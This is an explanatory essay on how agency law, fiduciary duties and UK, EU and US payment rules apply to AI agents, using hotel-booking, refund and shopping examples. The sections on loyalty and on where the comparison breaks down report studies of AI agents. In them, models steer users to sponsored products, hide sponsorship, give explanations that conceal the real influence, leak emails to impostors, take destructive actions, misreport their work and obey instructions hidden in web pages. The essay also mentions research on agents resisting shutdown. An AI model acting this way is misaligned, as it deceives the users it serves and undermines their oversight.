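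None of this helps the fraudster, because the law protects honest belief and he knew he was not entitled to the eight refunds. The bank can demand all £4,000 back if it can find him, even though every payment was within the limit.

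## Can agency law supply the duties that an AI agent cannot owe?

The rules on authority protect people who deal with a legal agent, while fiduciary duties protect the principal, who has handed over money or information and can't watch every step. These duties require the legal agent to put the principal's interests first. A refund clerk owes them to her bank, but the AI refund agent owes no duties to anyone because only a person can have a legal duty.

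Some scholars still find the duties useful, as a guide for developers or a template for new rules. Others think the comparison with human agents misleads people about what they are buying.

### What a legal agent owes its principal

| Duty | Section of the Restatement | What it means for a refund clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | § 8.01 | She acts for the bank's benefit, not her own or a customer's |
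| Care | § 8.08 | She works as carefully and competently as refund clerks normally do |
| Obedience | § 8.09 | She stays within her authority and follows lawful instructions |
| Disclosure | § 8.11 | She tells the bank what it would want to know, such as a fifth request from the same person |

Loyalty means that a legal agent may not secretly profit from the principal's business, act for the other side, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's benefit. If the clerk took £50 from a customer for approving a refund, the bank could dismiss her and claim the £50 as well as any loss.

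These duties also let a principal give much shorter instructions. Without them, Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents*, the instructions would have to close every gap that a self-interested legal agent might use. For example, a bank does not have to tell its clerks in writing not to favour their relatives.

### One instruction, two readings

A manager tells her assistant to book a hotel near a conference for three nights, at up to £200 a night. The instruction allows either Hotel A, which costs £180 and is five minutes' walk away, or Hotel B, which costs £195 and is fifteen minutes away.

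A loyal assistant books Hotel A because it is cheaper and nearer. Under the Restatement, he must reasonably infer what the manager wants, and people generally want both. If the cheaper hotel had been farther away, he might have asked her. Suppose Hotel B secretly pays him 8% of the bill, so that booking it earns him £46.80 and costs her an extra £45. If he books it, he follows her literal instruction but breaks his duty of loyalty. Kolt quotes Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, as saying that a legal agent may not use gaps in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents.

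Next the manager gives the same instruction to an AI agent. Hotel B pays the 8% to the agent's maker, which has instructed the agent in its system prompt to prefer partner hotels that fit the request. The agent books Hotel B and truthfully reports that it has found a room near the venue and within budget. The agent earns nothing, but its maker earns £46.80 and may have stated in its terms of service that it owes users no loyalty.

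Language models do behave like this when given a reason to. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of how 23 models handled commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Models also hid the sponsorship from users and, when the system prompt called for it, promoted payday loans. They did this mainly by omitting information and choosing what to mention first, without lying outright. The study shows that models will go along with such a scheme, but it does not measure how many companies run one.

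### Why the usual remedies work poorly

Kolt starts from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises when one person relies on another whose goals differ from hers and whom she can't fully observe. AI agents present the same difficulties. A user can't easily tell beforehand whether a general assistant can do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well. The agent also needs discretion. Kolt's example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000, which doesn't specify the site, the goods or how hard to press customers. On loyalty, he finds only limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, though they can serve their makers' interests or mislead their users.

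Delegation makes this harder to follow. A human legal agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a helper, except in an emergency. An AI agent may be able to start other agents or hire people online, and the user may know even less about these helpers than about the agent she chose.

Principals normally respond with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that none of them transfers well to AI agents.

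A bonus motivates a clerk because she wants money. Software doesn't want money, and training an agent to seek it would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. A bonus also won't cure incompetence, which causes many of an AI agent's failures. AI agents are hard to monitor because they can work faster than people can follow and may take unexpected steps. A second AI agent could watch the first, but it may share the same weaknesses, as in Anthropic's shop. Enforcement fails because fines, prison and disgrace don't deter software. The user can still switch an agent off, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it. Kolt also cites research on whether capable agents might resist being switched off.

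Kolt is right about incentives and punishment as far as the software goes, but losing them matters less than it seems. Employers rely on bonuses and warnings partly because they can't edit an employee as a developer can edit an agent. The company behind the agent does care about money and its reputation, as Kolt acknowledges in a footnote.

Kolt's argument about monitoring is too general, because monitoring detects disobedience far better than disloyalty. Kolt himself notes that developers can make AI agents record their activities in great detail, and that researchers can run experiments on them that they could never run on employees. Repeated £500 refunds are easy to spot however fast the agent works, because the bank knows what to look for. The hotel booking is much harder to catch because its log shows an ordinary room within budget. Only someone who knew about the commission, or compared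 thousands of bookings, would suspect anything.

Kolt proposes the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability in place of the old remedies. Visibility would come from identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time monitoring and logs, and greater access to the underlying models for outside auditors. Liability would compensate victims and give companies a reason to take care. Any liability regime has to specify who pays, in what circumstances and by what standard of care. Kolt warns that deciding who pays is hard because so many companies contribute to one agent.

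Inclusivity is the most debatable of the three. Kolt thinks that AI agents should serve a broader set of interests than the user's, since an agent that pursued only its user's profit might treat customers unfairly or buy goods that do serious environmental damage. The worry is reasonable, but a legal duty of inclusivity could weaken loyalty, because an agent that answers to society in general can justify almost any choice. The maker of the booking agent might defend a booking at Hotel B by arguing that it employs more local people. Kolt points out that the law already copes with divided duties, for example by requiring trustees to treat several beneficiaries impartially, but trustees know who their beneficiaries are.

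### Building the duties into software

Desai and Riedl agree that incentives and penalties work better on people than on programs, but they are much less worried about it. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and ask which engineering methods could prevent each one.

To limit an agent's authority, Desai and Riedl rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. An API accepts only certain requests, as the refund agent's payment tool does. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the legal discipline of a human agent. To handle incomplete instructions, they turn to value alignment, which means training a model to behave in ways people want and accept. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), compares this with implied authority, because both fill in what an instruction omits. For example, a well-aligned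 agent should infer that a student who wants help with a boring class does not want a bomb threat. Desai and Riedl take this example from an article warning about rogue agents.

Desai and Riedl find that work on AI alignment does not match agency law on loyalty or the treatment of third parties. Computer scientists have worked hard on getting a system to do what its user wants and no more. They have paid much less attention to whose interests the system serves when its maker or a seller also has a stake, or to what it should disclose to the people it deals with. Desai and Riedl want developers to include loyalty and conflicts of interest in alignment. They also want agents to explain themselves before acting, so that the user can stop a bad plan, and afterwards, so that she can correct a mistake.

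They are persuasive on authority. A clerk can exceed her limit, while a payment tool rejects any request above it. But an API checks the agent's request, not the reason for it, so the refund agent's payment tool accepted all eight fraudulent refunds, and a booking site would accept a reservation at either hotel.

Loyalty is harder to leave to developers, because the company that trains the agent may also earn the commission. That company has little reason to train it to turn down £46.80 a booking unless a law or an important customer requires this.

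Explanations may not expose the problem either. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues influenced models' answers through features such as the position of the correct option in the worked examples. The models gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the real influence. A booking agent might likewise say it chose Hotel B for its quiet rooms, even if something else influenced the choice. The plan it shows beforehand would help more if it had to list the cheaper hotel and any commission, because the manager could then judge the choice without trusting the agent's reasons.

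### Shadow principals

*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) focuses on the company that added the line about partner hotels. An AI agent supposedly acts for its user, but its developer shapes it through design and training and can continue to do so after the sale. Lee describes this influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. Lee therefore calls the developer a "shadow principal" and argues that existing agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with it. Agency law aims to let people rely on those who act for them, and a hidden second principal defeats that aim.

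Stocker and Lehr (2025) had applied the term to developers, platforms and advertisers three months earlier, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee would keep agency law but rework its existing fiduciary duties, such as loyalty, to account for shadow principals. In the hotel case, that could mean forbidding the maker to steer the agent towards hotels that pay commission unless the manager had knowingly agreed.

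Third-party influence is not entirely new, since human agents often serve more than one party. A financial adviser works for a firm that wants to sell its own funds, and the Restatement allows one legal agent to act for several principals. But the client knows that the adviser has an employer, and acting for principals with competing interests generally requires their consent. The manager in the example doesn't know about the system prompt, so she can't consent to it or allow for it. Agency law lacks a way to deal with influence that the user can't see, which is a narrower problem than the number of parties involved.

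A developer's influence is not always disloyal. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier paper by Cheong and co-authors, describes a seller who wants a cracked house described as well maintained. A human estate agent refuses because he could lose his licence, but an AI agent without safety rules may write the description. The paper concludes that undivided loyalty to the user would be dangerous because it would produce an "AI henchman" that carries out illegal orders.

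This objection is to a loyalty that agency law has never demanded. The duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and a human agent who helps with a fraud is liable for it. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings should likewise be loyal to their principals only within the law. A developer that blocks fraud is therefore doing roughly what the law would require of a human agent, whereas one that lets a hotel pay to be chosen for the user is not. A reworked duty of loyalty would have to distinguish the two. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as when a developer cites safety as its reason for blocking a competitor's website.

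### Where the comparison breaks down

Cheong and colleagues go further than Lee. They claim that nobody can say who the principal and the agent are, that AI agents can't fulfil the duties, and that the penalties that normally enforce those duties don't work.

The first claim resembles Lee's but involves more parties, including the companies that train and host the model. Outsiders can interfere too, because an agent may treat a sentence hidden in a web page as an instruction. Outsiders can try to persuade a human assistant, but they can't insert a thought into the assistant's reasoning.

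Cheong and colleagues support the second claim with other people's results, not an experiment of their own. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), one of their sources, records how AI agents failed when various people gave them requests. The table's figures on cost, reliability and instructions come from Bai and colleagues (2026), Rabanser and colleagues (2026) and Kwon and colleagues (2025).

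| Duty | What it takes for granted | Evidence that AI agents fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent can tell its principal from a stranger | Agents disclosed 124 emails, with bank and medical details, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent |
| Disclosure | The agent knows what it has done and what a task will cost | An agent reported deleting some names that were still in its current session. Usage on one coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same model |
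| Care | Competent agents perform consistently | In tests of 14 leading agents, 18 months of gains in accuracy had not brought matching gains in reliability |
| Obedience | The agent can carry out a clear instruction | Reasoning models scored below 25% on following instructions about how to reason |

One agent in *Agents of Chaos* reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. In another case, a false display name was enough to obtain an administrator's powers.

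These results are good reasons not to give such an agent unrestricted access to a mailbox, but they are weaker evidence against treating it as a legal agent. The models are already ageing, and Cheong and colleagues accept that the results may be different within a year. More importantly, human agents also leak secrets to convincing impostors, and this doesn't disqualify people from being legal agents. Agency law provides for such failures by making the agent liable.

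Their point about care is harder to answer with better models. A court can decide what a reasonable broker would have done by drawing on licensing exams, professional codes and decades of negligence cases. AI agents have benchmarks, but these rank models against each other and don't set a minimum acceptable level of performance, so a judge could still have no standard to apply even if agents kept improving.

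The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Agency law gives people a self-interested reason to be loyal, but this doesn't work on software, as Kolt also argues. Suing a company instead raises the problem of divided control that also affects negligence claims. Cheong and colleagues note that without internal records, it is hard to tell whether a bad result came from careless testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate compromise to prevent something worse.

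The comparison with human agents doesn't hold for vicarious liability either. Courts often decide whether an employer must pay by asking whether the employee was serving her own purposes, and an AI agent generally has none. *Agents Aren't Agents* sensibly concludes that it would be more natural to treat everything the agent does as part of the job and hold the provider fully responsible.

### Putting the duties on a company

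All these writers, by different reasoning, place the duties on the people behind the agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes an option that needs no new law, in which the customer could be the principal and the company that provides a purchasing agent could be her legal agent. Unlike the software, the company can owe loyalty and pay damages. *Agents Aren't Agents* reaches a similar result for LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books. The software can't be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be liable to the author and put her interests ahead of LitAI's. LitAI is therefore the author's legal agent.

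This works well for LitAI, which offers to represent authors, but less well for a company that sells a general assistant and says that users run it themselves. Courts would have to decide whether the company performs a service for someone or merely supplies a tool, as in the dispute over Workday's hiring software.

Even a company that is a legal agent can often reduce its duties by contract. Courts generally uphold such terms if the principal consents, and most people consent to terms of service without reading them. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that legislators have blocked this in some professions. California's Talent Agencies Act, for instance, requires a licence and forbids agencies from splitting fees with the employers who hire their clients. No similar law covers most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email.

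Stanford HAI's August 2026 policy brief *Designing Loyalty* recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer AI agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. It says that no rules currently require either group to disclose conflicts of interest. That is slightly too broad, because EU law already forbids traders from showing consumers search results without disclosing paid rankings, although it is unclear whether this covers an agent that books a room without showing any results.

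US Senator Mark Warner has introduced an AI AGENT Act. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, the bill would require consumer agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation and to keep records of their actions. These requirements resemble the duties of obedience and disclosure more than the duty of loyalty, so a disloyal booking at Hotel B could still be fully authorised and recorded.

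Cheong and colleagues suggest that makers could immediately begin stating clearly that their products are not fiduciaries and owe no loyalty. They also want records of who shaped an agent's behaviour and of each time a provider's rules or incentives overrode the user's goals. The records would be far more valuable than the statement. A warning that the booking agent owes her no loyalty would alert the manager to be careful, but a record of the instruction about partner hotels would give her evidence to show a court.

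The refund agent's principal is the bank, so a duty of loyalty would protect the bank and not its customers. A perfectly loyal agent might be worse for customers, since it would look for lawful reasons to refuse refunds. Customers therefore have to rely on the rules that require banks to treat them fairly.

The bank's own risk comes from the vendor. If the vendor charges for each chat, it earns more when the agent needs three chats to settle one refund, and the bank may not notice. Unlike the manager with her hotel, the bank can negotiate terms that require the vendor to refuse payments from others in connection with the agent, report known weaknesses and keep the logs. These terms turn loyalty and disclosure into promises by a company that can pay damages if it breaks them.

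They would not replace everything the bank loses along with the clerk. Her duty of care was never worth much in money, because few employers sue a clerk over £4,000 and few clerks could pay. Her duty of disclosure was worth more, because if she had become suspicious at the fifth request, she would have had to tell someone, even if no procedure mentioned repeated refunds. The agent will raise the alarm only if somebody anticipated the problem and built an alert for it.

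## What happens when a customer sends an AI agent to a bank?

Customers are also beginning to use AI agents to compare prices, fill in applications and pay. Usually a technology company, rather than the bank, makes and runs these agents. In consumer research for the FCA's Mills Review, one in five UK adults were already open to AI making decisions.

A bank's rules on staff and models do not cover a customer's AI agent, because the bank did not buy, test or instruct it. Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy household supplies and spend no more than £200 a month. The agent applies the limit to each order instead, and spends £900 in one month on five orders of £180. When the customer asks her bank for a refund, the bank replies that every payment came from software she had given access to her account.

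### Which category fits the agent?

The simplest approach is to treat the agent as a tool and its payments as the customer's own, just as contract law treats a firm's software. But many of a bank's safeguards work by making a person stop and think, so a scam warning has little effect if software clicks past it. Treating the agent as a tool also ignores the company that made it, which may influence where the agent shops.

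Under UK and EU law, a payment initiation service provider is a licensed firm that sends payment orders from accounts it does not hold, for example when a shopper pays a website straight from her bank account. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which are nearly identical on the points discussed here, give the provider access to the account, which is what an AI agent needs. But they also forbid the provider to change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment that the customer asked for. That rule suits a firm that passes on a finished order, but the shopping agent chooses the shop and the amount, so there is no finished order until the agent makes one.

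An agent that finds a loan or picks an investment looks more like a broker or a financial adviser. Firms that do this work generally need a regulator's permission and owe their customers duties. But an AI agent may both recommend and decide within seconds, whereas a human adviser leaves the decision to the client. The agent may also be a general assistant that discusses pensions once among unrelated tasks, and whose maker never planned to offer financial advice.

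Finally, the bank may take the agent for an intruder, because software that logs in with a customer's password looks much like a thief with a stolen one. Unlike the thief, the agent has the customer's permission, and a US dispute about shopping has tested whether that permission is enough.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts.

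On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or under a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that when a user tells the assistant to do something on Amazon's website, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court sent the case back to the district court (Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) gives the citation).

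Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), which also quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

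The ruling puts the agent in the customer category, at least under anti-hacking law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court was deciding a new question on the facts presented. The assistant in this case worked through the user's own browser, and a court might treat an agent differently if it logs in from its maker's servers. The decision does not oblige any website to admit an AI agent, and a company can still try to block one by technical means.

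This reasoning has a drawback for customers, because treating the user as the one who enters the website makes it easier to argue that she also makes the payment.

### US banks restrict outside agents

Sunil (2026), in *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*, reports that major US banks are restricting AI agents because they fear unauthorised transactions and financial losses. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank was stopping outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes a narrower measure, aimed at some of the services through which customers share their login details.

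Public evidence of such losses is thin. The news site Axios reported that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes.

Banks still have good reason to be cautious, because a password usually opens the whole account. A customer who shares it with a shopping agent cannot limit the agent to £200. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) likewise presents the dispute as one about credentials, permissions and financial data. Blocking agents also serves a bank's commercial interest in keeping customers in its own app.

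A British or EU bank has less freedom than a US bank to turn away an AI agent. It must give a licensed payment initiation provider access to a customer's account unless it has justified, documented reasons to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access. It could turn away an unlicensed agent that types in a customer's password, but would find it much harder to refuse the same agent if it used a licensed provider's connection. US federal law has no equivalent licence.

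### When a technology company needs authorisation

The maker of an AI agent has something to gain from a UK licence, and it may be required to hold one. That depends on whether its activities fall inside the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that do not. Authorisation here means permission for a company to operate, whereas in payment law it means a customer's consent to a payment. On 24 November 2026 the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology companies and social media platforms that plan to offer AI agents in finance.

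A company that describes itself as a technology provider may still need authorisation, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation according to what a business does. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions among the activities that may require it. The FCA said it can intervene against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation, and will if necessary.

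Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, places the threshold for needing authorisation where an agent goes from giving information to acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. This rule of thumb is useful but incomplete, since financial advice can need authorisation even if no money moves.

Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others will need it later, as they gain new functions. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information. Suppose this app explains how credit cards work. An update that lets it read a customer's bank accounts could turn it into a regulated account information service. Sending her application to a lender could be credit broking, and paying her bills could be a payment service.

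Somebody has to plan and build each of these functions in ordinary software, but an AI agent may gain one when its maker connects it to a new tool or replaces its language model. A company could therefore cross the perimeter without deciding to. An agent's memory can also bring what it says closer to personal advice. "People of your age often pay more into a pension" is fairly general information, but it comes closer to personal advice if the agent has spent six months discussing the customer's salary and debts. The FCA acknowledged that personalised context makes these questions complex, and it plans to keep assessing agents as they change.

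UK Finance, the banks' trade body, had asked for the regulatory perimeter to be a priority. UK Finance (2026) wants "same risk, same regulation" for new intermediaries between banks and consumers. Its members would benefit if new competitors faced the same costs, but the principle is sound, because a customer who receives bad advice loses the same amount whoever gave it.

### Consent and limits

A regulated firm also has to prepare for customers who send agents. According to Albu, the FCA expects the firm to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The firm should consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so. Its senior managers remain accountable.

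In separate guidance, the FCA says consumers can give an agent authority by approving each transaction or by setting limits in advance within which it can act. Business Quarter reports that the FCA also encourages consumers to find out what protection they have before anything goes wrong. O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that the regulator says agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

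Most of this consists of questions for firms to consider. A bank must still decide for itself whether "up to £200 a month" is a valid instruction and how it would learn of the limit. The Mills Review had recommended that consumers be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the review also discusses a separate identity for each agent, so that a firm could see who is acting, for whom and with what authority. The UK does not yet define such an identity. Companies have begun to set their own standards, and the review warns that these may not work together.

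The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, in which technology companies, financial firms and policymakers would examine how AI agents can fit into the UK market. The FCA has opened registration of interest but, according to Stan, has not set a date.

### The regulators' joint papers

The FCA's statement followed several joint publications by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings the FCA together with the UK's regulators for competition, data protection and communications. One agent may concern all four regulators, because it can handle personal data, steer purchases, search the web and move money in a single task.

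DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (31 March 2026) is a foresight paper and expressly not a statement of policy. In it, the four regulators agree that existing UK rules apply to AI agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to comply with the law. They also identify a problem with consent, because an agent may compare offers, accept the terms and pay almost simultaneously, leaving the user no time to follow. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* calls this "action bundling" because it merges what would normally be separate consumer decisions.

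The DRCF suggests clear thresholds above which an agent must ask for human approval, and perhaps disclosure of any partnerships that influence what it recommends. A per-order threshold would not have helped the customer with five orders of £180. The paper also covers what the law firm Ashurst calls the "many hands" problem, the gap in how responsibility is divided between model developer, vendor and deployer. Personal agents add the customer, who gave the instructions, as another party.

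*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out the regulators' work on personal AI agents and how existing law applies to them. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers about that work and about what they expect from companies bringing these products to market (DRCF, 2026). Some companies had come to them early but others had not, and the regulators complained in the letter that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

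### AI agents that trade

Brokers have been more open to customers' AI agents than banks have. Robinhood, a US trading platform, launched accounts for these agents in July 2026 and attracted at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million users within a month, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). Customers can limit the money an agent may use and disconnect it. Robinhood says customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what the agents do.

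The clearest EU guidance so far, according to Adoni, is a February 2026 briefing on "AI-based algorithmic trading systems" from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. A customer's AI agent can do this. But the main duties, such as testing systems and being able to cancel orders, apply to investment firms, not to a person trading her own savings. Her broker has duties for its own systems but did not design her agent. Adoni thinks that neither ESMA nor the EU AI Act yet adequately addresses such agents.

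Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called it unrealistic for humans to approve every trade at the speed AI agents work. As alternatives, she mentioned kill switches and circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. She also worries that many agents may do the same thing at once. Of ten large brokers and platforms that let AI agents connect, nine accept Anthropic's Claude, so agents that share this model could well make the same mistakes.

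### When is a payment authorised in the UK and the EU?

If a customer did not authorise a payment, her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If she did, the bank has carried out her order and she must try to recover the money some other way. A payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form and by the procedure agreed with her bank.

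An instruction to spend up to £200 a month could be consent to a series of payments. If so, the series would include the first £180 order but not the other four, because the second would already bring the total to £360. Payment law treats each payment as a whole, so the customer would claim 4 × £180 = £720, rather than only the £700 above her limit.

The bank would answer that she told only the agent about the limit, and that the five orders arrived in the agreed form from software she had equipped to send them. This resembles an argument from apparent authority. The wording of the regulations favours the customer, because it requires the payer's own consent, but the bank has the better practical argument, since no bank can check a limit it has never seen. British courts seem not to have decided the point for AI agents.

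The next step is authentication, meaning proof that the right person is paying. For most online payments, the bank must check two independent things, such as a password and a phone or a fingerprint, and tie the check to a particular amount and payee. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says this system was designed for payments started by humans and doesn't suit autonomous agents well. An agent can hold a password but can't supply a fingerprint. Either the customer must approve each payment, which makes the agent much less useful, or the payment must fit an exception, such as the one for payees the customer has listed as trusted.

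If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded. That proof is not necessarily enough to show that she consented.

She can still lose her refund if, deliberately or through gross negligence, she fails to protect her security details or follow the account's terms. A customer who gave an agent her password when the terms forbade it would risk this. But if the law required the two-part check and the bank did not carry it out, she does not bear the loss unless she acted fraudulently. So the result may depend more on how the bank handled the login than on what she told the agent.

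EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for PSD2 in November 2025, but the present rules continue during the transition.

### Errors and tricks

An agent can stay within its spending limit and still pay the wrong person. Suppose the customer asks her agent to pay £50 to Jo Smith, and it picks the wrong Jo Smith from her contacts. The bank has paid the account number it received, so in law it has carried out the payment correctly. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but if they fail, the customer bears the loss, as she would if she had mistyped the number.

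Fraud rules also fit poorly when a fraudster deceives the agent instead of the customer. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. If a fraudster hides an instruction in a web page and a shopping agent obeys it, the customer may have known nothing about the payment, and the bank could argue that nobody deceived her. She would have to argue instead that she never authorised the payment. That argument seems strong, but a bank that treats the agent as her tool will resist it.

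The consumer organisation Which? sees a similar risk for credit cards. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a card company can be liable alongside a shop that fails to deliver or sells faulty goods, usually if the item cost more than £100. This protection requires a direct link between the cardholder, the card company and the shop. Which? warns that a bank may claim that an AI agent breaks the link. That claim looks weak if the agent only places an order in the customer's name, but stronger if the agent's maker takes the customer's money and pays the shop itself.

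### Regulation E in the United States

In the United States, Regulation E governs debit cards and electronic transfers. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If the consumer gave that person her card, code or other means of access, the transfer does not count as unauthorised unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

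If a consumer gives a relative or colleague access to her account and that person takes more than she allowed, the official commentary makes her fully liable until she notifies the bank. The rule is harsh but simple, because she, not the bank, chose whom to trust.

Applying it to an AI agent requires deciding who started the transfer. "Person" covers people and organisations, so the software does not qualify. If the agent is the customer's tool, as the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might suggest, she started the transfer herself and it was not unauthorised. If the technology company started it, she still loses, because she had given that company access and the exclusion applies. In the shopping case she also benefited from the transfer, because she received the goods.

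The customer has a better claim if an outsider took control of the agent. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief or fraudster obtained the means of access, and it does not make careless consumers pay more. But a fraudster who secretly gives the agent an instruction never obtains her password. A court would have to decide whether misusing the agent counts as obtaining the means of access.

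### £200 allowed, £900 spent

What happens to the customer's £720 therefore depends mainly on where her limit was. The US column assumes the same purchases in dollars from an American account.

| How the agent pays | UK payment rules | US Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| She approves each order in her banking app | Authorised, so no refund | Authorised, so no refund |
| It uses her saved login or card, and only the agent knows the limit | Open to dispute, and may depend on the bank's terms and checks | No refund for transfers before she tells the bank to stop |
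| The bank itself holds the £200 limit | The bank should reject the second order, or refund it if it pays | Arguably an error that the bank must correct |

The last arrangement already exists in Britain as variable recurring payments. A customer approves a licensed provider once and sets a maximum for each payment and for each month. The bank stores these limits and rejects any payment that would exceed them. The agent could misread "£200 a month" as badly as before, but the bank would reject its second order. The same difference exists between a limit in the refund agent's instructions and one in its payment tool.

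If the bank owes her nothing, she can try the shop. The orders probably bind her, because the shop had no reason to doubt them. But UK and EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, so she may be able to return most of the supplies and lose only the postage.

Her remaining claim is against the company behind the agent. If the company provides a service to her in the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires it to use reasonable care and skill, and its terms cannot exclude that duty. A statement like Robinhood's that customers are solely responsible would not be a complete defence to such a claim. She would still have to show that a careful company would have caught the mistake, perhaps by having the agent repeat the limit back to her before its first order.

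The customer would also have to prove what she asked for. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects disputes to depend at first on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including the user's original instruction and the version of the agent that acted. The bank's records show five payments of £180, but the words "£200 a month" are in a chat log that the technology company keeps, and the customer may have to request it before she can make her case to anyone.

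## Should AI agents have a legal category of their own?

If a bank clerk carelessly gives a customer the wrong payment date and the customer loses £40 as a result, the bank probably owes her the money, but if an AI agent makes the same mistake, the bank may owe her nothing. This difference is an unintended result of applying a rule about employees to an AI agent, which isn't an employee.

Courts could close this gap by gradually adapting existing law, or legislators could tell them to treat an AI agent's conduct as an employee's. The state could require AI agents to have a registered owner and insurance. Or the law could make the agent, or a company built around it, a legal person that the customer could sue.

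### Let courts adapt the existing law

In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball argues for keeping the existing legal categories. He argues that nobody can design a complete legal framework for AI agents from scratch, because nobody can foresee the disputes. Agency law has already developed through centuries of disputes. Suppose you hire a man to move your furniture, and he hits someone's car while stopping for packing tape and a lottery ticket. Judges have long experience of deciding whether you must pay, and can reason from such cases to new ones.

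Under Ball's proposal, an AI agent is a tool and its user is responsible for what it does, including any crimes it commits on the user's behalf, unless it wildly exceeds the scope of its "employment". A court would determine that scope from the user agreement, the user's prompts and perhaps the system prompt, depending on whether the user knew about it. If the user asks for a flight and the agent picks a rather expensive one, the user will probably have to pay. But if, in Ball's example, the agent arranges to kidnap an airline executive's son in exchange for tickets, the developer may be responsible instead.

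Ball also doubts that there is a natural point at which software stops being a tool. Capability doesn't mark one, since a trading program can make millions of dollars in a day and still be unable to write a poem. The fact that nobody fully understands how a language model works doesn't mark one either. Most drivers don't understand their car's lane-keeping system, but they are still at fault if they use it irresponsibly and crash.

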